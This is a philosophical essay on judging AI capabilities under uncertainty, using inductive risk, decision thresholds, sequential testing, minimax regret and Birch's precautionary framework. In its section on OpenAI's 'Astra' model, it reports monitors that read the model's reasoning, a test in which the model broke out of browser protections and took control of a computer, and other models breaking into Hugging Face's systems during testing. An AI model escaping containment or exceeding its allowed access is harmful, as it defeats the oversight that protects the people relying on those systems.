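McClelland's argument does not extend to most questions about intelligence. Scientists also learned about intelligence mainly from living things, so the second step still holds. But they can check whether a machine can plan by giving it something new to plan. Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 about impossible designs in a different way and discovered that it could recognize them. No similar experiment would show whether Opus 5 feels anything. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires conscious understanding could still use McClelland's argument.

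Suspending judgement about *general* intelligence is more reasonable, because nobody knows how far scores on different tests come from the same source in training. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by studying more machines. Waiting is pointless only when the dispute is just about the word "intelligent".

### How much evidence is enough?

Clifford's principle does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

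In *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, Henschen traces the term "inductive risk" to Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner argues that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that it is probable enough. The probability required depends on the harm a mistake would do, so scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

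As Elliott (2011) explains, values can affect how much evidence to demand for a claim without being reasons to accept it. For example, a company's hope of selling a model is not evidence that the model can plan.

Jeffrey thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who use the result. Suppose a laboratory finds that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free from live virus. A vet might be willing to give it to a pet monkey, while a doctor with the same information would not give it to a child. If the laboratory just declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will mislead one of them.

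His argument also shows the problem with the bare claim that AGI has arrived. Nobody can work out how much harm a mistaken verdict would do without knowing how people will act on it. A firm may use a model for work, a laboratory may restrict access to it, and a newspaper reader may do nothing, so there is no single level of confidence that Huang should have reached before posting.

Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so she is still accepting hypotheses. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. This seems right, since a forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain without being sure that 70 is exactly the right number. But Jeffrey admitted that his view does not look much like ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without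 saying how probable they are.

Heather Douglas makes a better objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists take risks long before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later examined the same slides of rat liver twice more, and the three evaluations produced different tumour counts. The paper industry had asked for the last evaluation, in 1990, in which seven pathologists used a majority vote to settle the slides they disagreed on.

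Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 evaluation. In such an evaluation, a pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, and one who counts them all as cancer makes it look more dangerous. So someone has already chosen which mistakes to risk before a regulator receives a probability.

AI researchers make similar choices. A tester has to decide how to score Opus 5 when it states that a load is too great but marks the problem "solved". ARC Prize had to decide what the software should let Astra remember. Jeffrey's advice is still good for testers, but they should report choices like these along with the probability, and show how much different choices would change the result.

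### Turning the costs of error into a threshold

Jeffrey used a standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to pick the action with the best expected result. The same rule gives a threshold for verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that a system has a capacity, *A* the harm from a false attribution, and *D* the harm from a false denial.

A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. A "no" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *D*. A "yes" is therefore better when:

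*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

which is the same as:

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model can make complicated plans. A laboratory has to decide whether to guard against the model planning to break into other computers, and a hospital has to decide whether to let it plan patients' treatment. The costs in the table are invented.

| Who decides | Cost of false attribution | Cost of false denial | Say "yes" above | Verdict at 50% |
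|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 (unnecessary guards) | 4 (an unguarded break-in) | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | Yes |
| Hospital | 4 (harmed patients) | 1 (unnecessary work for doctors) | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | No |

The laboratory should treat the model as able to plan and the hospital should not, although they agree about the evidence. Each is deciding which mistake to risk, so their verdicts would contradict each other only if they presented them as beliefs about the model.

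All that matters about the two errors is how bad they are relative to each other, so nobody has to put an exact number on the harm to a patient. But the formula also needs a probability, and McClelland would say that there is none to use for artificial consciousness. It also assumes that the verdict has to be given now, when often we could run another test first.

### Wald's stopping rule

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for inspecting goods without testing more of them than necessary. The inspector decides in advance how often she is willing to accept a bad batch and how often she is willing to reject a good one. After each test, she either gives a verdict or continues.

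The tester might accept a 5% chance of crediting a machine with a capacity it lacks and a 5% chance of missing one it has. She then multiplies the likelihood ratios from independent tests until the product reaches 19 to 1 for or against the capacity, and gives the matching verdict.

The number 19 comes from the error rates. A system with the capacity is at least 19 times as likely as one without it to produce any given series of results that ends in a "yes". Systems with the capacity get a "yes" about 95% of the time, so systems without it get one at most about 95% ÷ 19 = 5% of the time.

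In the earlier invented example, each pass on a planning test multiplied the odds by three, and each failure divided them by seven. Three passes give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is more than 19, so the tester can stop and say "yes". Two failures in a row give 49 to 1 against, so she can stop and say "no". If the model fails the first test, it will need five passes after that to bring the odds above 19.

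A ratio of 19 to 1 describes the strength of the evidence, and a tester who began with serious doubts will still have some. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance the model could plan, three passes raise it to 87%, which is enough to meet the hospital's threshold of 80%.

The 5% limit is also arbitrary. If false attribution would be much worse than false denial, the tester can allow false attribution only 1% of the time. She then needs a ratio of 95 to 1, or five passes, for a "yes". She should choose the limit before she sees the results.

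### A standard that nothing can meet

Suppose a sceptic also starts by demanding 19 to 1, but triples her demand whenever the model passes a test.

| Passes | Strength of the evidence | Fixed demand | Demand that triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 3 | 19 | 57 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 171 |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 513 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 19 | 1,121,931 |

After *n* passes, the evidence is worth 3ⁿ and she demands 19 × 3ⁿ. The evidence is always one nineteenth of what she demands, so no number of passes is enough. If she only doubled her demand after each pass, the eighth would satisfy her. A strict or even a rising standard can therefore be fair, as long as enough good results would eventually meet it.

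The sceptic can still say "no" if the model fails twice at the start, or she can delay, but her method never lets her say "yes". When she says "not yet" after ten passes, other people learn nothing about the model, because she would have said the same about any model. Similarly, an enthusiast who finds a new excuse for every failure can never say "no".

In practice, people are more likely to call for a new and harder test after each success than to announce that they are tripling their demands. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as discovering that the model had trained on similar puzzles, but that is a reason for giving the old passes less weight, not for raising the standard. If training has reduced the value of each pass from 3 to 1.125, as in the earlier example, a model can still reach 19 to 1, but it needs 25 passes.

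Higher stakes are another good reason to demand stronger evidence. A firm that has let a model book flights may want more before letting it plan the evacuation of a building, but it does not have to withdraw its verdict about flights.

Frequent releases can also delay a verdict indefinitely, even if nobody changes the standard. A three-month trial of Astra that began on the day of its release would have ended after ARC Prize listed a score for GPT-6.2. Results from one model are weak evidence about the next, so someone who will judge only the newest model may never finish a trial.

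### When another test is worth its cost

More testing can reduce both kinds of error, but it takes money and time. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million. Jeffrey, discussing Plato's *Meno*, points out that an unpromising inquiry can be worthwhile if the answer is valuable enough. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is just enough to justify looking.

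A test is useful for a decision only if one of its possible results would change that decision. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can plan well enough to book staff travel unsupervised. Suppose also that a false "yes" would cost $40,000 in missed flights and lost business, and a false "no" would cost $10,000 in unnecessary wages. The firm should say "yes" only if it thinks the chance is above 80%, so for now it should say "no", at an expected cost of $5,000.

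The firm could run one of the planning tests. A pass would raise the probability to 75%, which is still below the threshold, and a failure would lower it. The firm would say "no" either way, so it should not pay for just one test.

Two tests are different, because two passes would raise the probability to 90% and change the verdict to "yes". The calculation is:

- A model that can plan passes both tests 81% of the time, and one that cannot passes both 9% of the time.
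- The firm would wrongly say "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5%, at an expected cost of $1,800.
- It would wrongly say "no" with probability 0.5 × 0.19 = 9.5%, at an expected cost of $950.
- The total is $2,750, compared with $5,000 without any tests.

The two tests are therefore worth running if they cost the firm at most $2,250 in total, including anything it loses while it waits for the results. If the model fails the first test, the firm can save money by cancelling the second, since passing it could no longer change the verdict.

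Even a perfect test would be worth no more than $5,000 to this firm, because that is the most it can expect to save by avoiding mistakes. If every useful test costs more than that, the firm should stop testing and keep paying people to book its flights, even though it still doesn't know whether the model can plan.

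## How can people act when they cannot agree on a verdict?

The firm that wanted a model to book its flights had one estimate of the model's chances and one view of how bad each possible error would be. Members of a hospital board may disagree about both. Suppose the finance director thinks there is a 75% chance that a new model can plan nurses' shifts. After weighing the harm of a wrong "yes" against that of a wrong "no", he decides that any chance above 60% justifies a "yes". The chief nurse puts the chance at 50%, and she requires 80% because she worries more about understaffed wards. He should therefore say "yes", and she should say "no".

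Persuading her on only one point would not change her answer. If she accepted his probability of 75%, it would still fall short of her 80% threshold. If she accepted his 60% threshold instead, her probability of 50% would still be too low. They could average their figures, which gives a probability of 62.5%, a threshold of 70% and the answer "no". But averaging rewards exaggeration, because the director could change the answer to "yes" by claiming to be 95% sure.

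The board faces deep uncertainty because its members disagree about both probabilities and values. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) warns against choosing the best action for a single prediction in such cases. People may get stuck arguing about the prediction, or agree on a plan that fails if the prediction is wrong.

### Plans that hold up under many assumptions

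Lempert and Popper instead suggest starting with a plan and looking for the conditions in which it would fail. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to stress-test plans against many possible futures rather than trying to predict the future better.

A water agency in Southern California tried this in 2007. Its long-range plan left out climate change, so RAND researchers used a computer model to test it under 200 sets of assumptions about rainfall, costs and the agency's performance. In nearly 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. The high costs arose only when three things happened together: much less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

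The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years. If the gap between supply and demand had grown past a set limit, the agency would take further action. This change alone reduced the number of expensive cases to about 30, and the agency then added some early improvements that reduced it to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that even people who doubted climate change supported the result, which shows how people can agree on a plan while disagreeing about the forecast. The figures come from a model, so they do not show that the region ended up with more water.

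The hospital board could similarly let the model draft the shifts for one ward, with a nurse checking every draft. The board would agree beforehand how few mistakes in three months would justify adding a second ward, and which mistake would end the trial. The director, who expects the trial to succeed, and the chief nurse, who expects it to fail, can both vote for it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much in six months that five years would be far too long to wait between checks on an AI model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers keep gathering information about what AI systems can do and prepare for abrupt changes.

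### Minimax regret

A simple rule for choosing without probabilities is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a laboratory does not know whether its new model can break into other computers. It can treat the model as capable and keep it off every network, treat it as incapable and take no precautions, or let it work provisionally with safeguards.

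| Treatment | Cost if the model can break in | Cost if it cannot | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capable | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| As incapable | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Provisionally, with safeguards | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The lowest possible cost is 0 whether or not the model can break in, so each option's regret equals its cost. The provisional option is never the best choice in hindsight, but its worst regret is only 3, so the laboratory should choose it.

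People can agree on the provisional option without agreeing on how bad the two errors are. Someone might rate an unguarded break-in at 100 instead of 10, or keeping a harmless model off the network at 20 instead of 6. The provisional option would still have the smallest worst-case regret, as long as they rate each error above 3.

The cost of the safeguards matters much more. Suppose they need so many staff that they would cost 7 instead of 2 if the model turned out to be harmless. The provisional option's worst regret rises to 7, so the laboratory should now treat the model as capable, which has a worst regret of 6. The safeguards would then cost more than keeping the model off the network both if it can break in (3 against 0) and if it can't (7 against 6), so nobody should choose them, however likely they think a break-in is. People who disagree about the model should therefore spend some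 of their time finding out what the safeguards would cost.

A weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when people have good estimates of them. If everyone agreed that the model had only a 1% chance of being able to break in, taking no precautions would have an expected cost of 0.1, compared with about 2 for the safeguards, yet the rule would still favour the safeguards. The rule is most useful when estimates differ widely, and people can check whether the disagreement changes the best choice. With the original costs, the provisional option has the lowest expected cost for any probability between about 22% and 57%, so two people who put the chance at 25% and 55% can both choose it without settling their disagreement.

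### Separate verdicts for separate purposes

People can also avoid some disagreements by giving a separate verdict for each purpose. The table shows four purposes that need different evidence.

| Purpose | Example of a question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Could it break into a well-protected computer? | Its best results, with good tools and many attempts |
| Reliance at work | Will it book the right flights nearly every time? | Its usual results, with the firm's own software |
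| Legal responsibility | Who should pay if it books the wrong ones? | Who controlled it and who could have prevented the mistake |
| Moral treatment | Could anyone harm it? | Signs that it can suffer |

Astra's two ARC scores illustrate the difference between the first two. Someone setting safety limits should give more weight to the 99.9% score, because an attacker would also give the model the best software he could find. An employer whose software keeps only the model's notes should give more weight to the 62.7% score. Both can act without deciding which score shows how intelligent Astra is.

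An employer can also change her verdict as results come in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a policy that gives an AI system less authority when its behaviour gets worse and more when the evidence for it improves. The policy intervened more often when the system was unreliable, without permanently giving up the benefits of using it. But the researchers designed the unreliable behaviour themselves, and a real firm might be slower to notice when its model gets worse.

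Legal responsibility depends even less on how intelligent a system is. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took his claim to a tribunal, the airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. It did not have to decide whether the chatbot was intelligent, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for what its website told people.

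### How OpenAI treated Astra before it had a finding

OpenAI acted on a limited verdict about safety in August 2026, a month before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Its rules class a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can do either of two things:

- Find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
- Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

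On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and advice from experts. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements.

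According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a significant number of projects were still on hold because of these precautions on 18 August. OpenAI also expects staff to pause work if the monitors report a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

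On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the computer.

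By then, OpenAI had restarted a large training run that it had been holding back. It kept other restrictions and limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this limit would also hinder some businesses and public agencies that wanted to fix their own security flaws.

OpenAI was right to act in August, and would have been right even if Astra had turned out to be less capable. It would then have lost some time and computing power to the precautions. Waiting for a finding would have meant using weaker controls on a model that could take over a computer. Only part of the slowdown came from the suspicion about Astra. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

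But OpenAI itself wrote the definition of "Critical", ran the tests it described and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It promised in August to involve government agencies and safety organizations in testing, but OpenAI alone decided how much risk to accept.

### Birch's framework

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a way for people to act when they cannot agree on a verdict. He led the 2021 review of sentience in crabs and octopuses, and the book extends that review's approach to brain-injured patients, human fetuses, insects and AI. He begins with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after brain inflammation. Her carers assumed she was unconscious and did not explain her treatment. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful it had been to have fluid suctioned through her mouth.

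Birch wants decision-makers to stop asking whether a being is sentient and ask whether it is a "sentience candidate". A being is a candidate if the evidence:

1. shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions that affect the being; and
2. is good enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions.

Birch does not count a being as a candidate for sentience just because we cannot rule its sentience out. We know so little about sentience that, by that standard, "Nothing would be ruled out." He calls a being an "investigation priority" if the evidence falls short but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity may be putting it at risk. He puts large language models in this group. They have learned from so much human writing that they can imitate what people say about their feelings, so he would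 look for evidence in how they work inside.

Calling something a candidate does not settle how to treat it. Birch argues that people have a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and that they must therefore consider precautions in proportion to the risk. He proposes four tests, which he calls the PARC tests. Suppose someone wants to ban boiling crabs alive:

- **Permissibility in principle:** Would a ban violate basic rights or depart too far from shared values?
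- **Adequacy:** Would it reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level?
- **Reasonable necessity:** Could a less burdensome rule, such as requiring cooks to stun crabs first, achieve as much?
- **Consistency:** Does it fit the way the law treats other animals, and would it create a serious new risk?

Scientists would decide whether crabs are candidates. A panel of about 150 citizens, chosen at random to resemble the population, would then apply the four tests. The citizens would hear from experts, discuss the options in groups of 10 to 25 and vote. Elected politicians would still make the law. Birch wants citizens to apply the tests because experts otherwise build their own values into their advice. When British scientists advised closing schools in March 2020, for example, they implicitly judged that protecting hospitals and vulnerable patients outweighed the harm to children. Birch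 objects that a few advisers made that choice for everyone, though he does not claim that they were wrong.

Being a candidate does not guarantee protection. If microscopic dust mites became candidates, a panel could decide there was no sensible way to help them. But Birch insists that somebody reach a decision, which the judges at Valladolid did not do, and revisit it when new evidence appears.

### What changes when the question is intelligence

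One could adapt the framework to ask whether a system is a candidate for a particular capacity. Astra was a reasonable candidate for critical hacking ability on 7 August. OpenAI had positive evidence from its tests and knew enough about the danger to design safeguards, although its phrase "cannot rule out" sounds like the standard Birch rejects.

Questions about candidates of this kind can be settled quickly. OpenAI answered its question about Astra to its own satisfaction in less than four weeks. By contrast, Birch doubts that anyone will ever have a definitive test for sentience, and expects people to go on combining many inconclusive pieces of evidence. Imitation is also less of a problem here than it is with sentience, because a model that breaks into a computer has really done so, whereas a chatbot that writes that it is in pain may feel nothing.

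Mistakes about sentience and mistakes about intelligence differ mainly in who suffers from them. If cooks wrongly assume that a crab cannot feel pain, the crab suffers. If a laboratory wrongly assumes that a model cannot hack, other people suffer, and if a hospital wrongly assumes that a model can plan treatment, its patients suffer. Caution about sentience therefore usually means treating a being as if it may be sentient, while caution about intelligence can mean treating a model as if it has an ability or as if it lacks one, depending on the purpose.

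Birch also warns against treating intelligence as a sign of sentience, since he thinks a computer emulation of an animal's brain might be sentient without being very intelligent.

Citizens' panels would also have to make decisions in advance. Birch's procedure takes about six days, after a public consultation on the options, whereas OpenAI announced its restrictions the day after it reached its conclusion. A panel could not have met in time, but it could have decided months earlier how much risk a company may take with a model that might be able to hack. Birch similarly argues that, for sentient AI, regulation should run ahead of the risks that current technology poses.

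### The objection that precaution can justify anything

Almost any action carries some risk, so a determined person can defend almost any policy as a precaution. Birch's own example is closing schools as a precaution against the virus, but Sarah Lewis and colleagues later argued that the precautionary principle required keeping them open, to protect children from lost learning, isolation and abuse.

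Birch replies that people should look for a response in proportion to both risks and, if there isn't one, judge which risk is worse. He thereby concedes that appealing to precaution does not settle such cases. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues likewise observe in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that the practical implications depend on which risks count as excessive. But the four tests do rule out some responses. For example, a laboratory that wanted to shelve every model because one might be dangerous would have to explain why isolating that one was not enough.

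Lakhany objects that Birch cannot both stay neutral between theories and give guidance. Birch treats biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, as a reasonable position. His test nevertheless excludes plants because it requires a kind of evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. If he dropped the requirement, every living thing would be a candidate and the test would give no guidance.

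Birch answers that biopsychists can accept that their view is too speculative to guide policy for now. Some might, but Lakhany is right that requiring such evidence means taking a side. The problem is smaller for abilities like hacking, because people with very different theories of intelligence can agree that a model that writes working attacks is dangerous.

### The objection that provisional measures become permanent

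An expiry date does not guarantee that a temporary measure will end. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for three years. Parliament still has to renew the tax every year, and it always does.

Safeguards on an AI model could last in the same way, because an official who lifts them takes the blame if something goes wrong, while few people notice the useful work the safeguards prevent. To see how the losses can add up, suppose that in the earlier table the safeguards on a harmless model cause a loss of 2 a month and the other losses occur only once. After four months the safeguards will have caused a loss of 8, more than the 6 the laboratory would have lost by treating the model as capable from the start.

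A better protection is to state in advance what evidence would end the measure, as the water agency did for changes to its plan. OpenAI did this in part when it said in August that it would hold back its largest training run until it had tested its safeguards and had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run ten days later, but it did not publish a figure that outsiders could use to check whether it had enough evidence.

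### The objection that splitting the question evades it

Someone who wanted to know whether Astra is intelligent may be disappointed to get four verdicts about hacking, flights, liability and suffering instead. Birch would probably not object, since in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) he recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with one that people can use.

Doctors sort brain-injured patients into categories such as "vegetative" and "minimally conscious", but when specialists checked these diagnoses more carefully, they found about 40% were wrong. Birch would have doctors describe each patient individually and give pain relief to anyone who shows signs of pain, whatever their category, so that a misdiagnosed patient would still get the right treatment.

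But a general verdict can suggest how a system will cope with a task that nobody has tested it on, while four separate verdicts about Astra are little help with a fifth task. Nobody can test a model on everything, so people who use one for unfamiliar work rely on some view of its general abilities, even if they never state it.

Splitting the question can also give companies an excuse to contradict themselves. A company might tell investors that its model thinks for itself and then tell a court that the model is only a tool. The company can reasonably give different verdicts for different purposes, since a model may be good enough to sell and still unfit to carry legal responsibility. But it should give investors and the court the same account of what the model can do.
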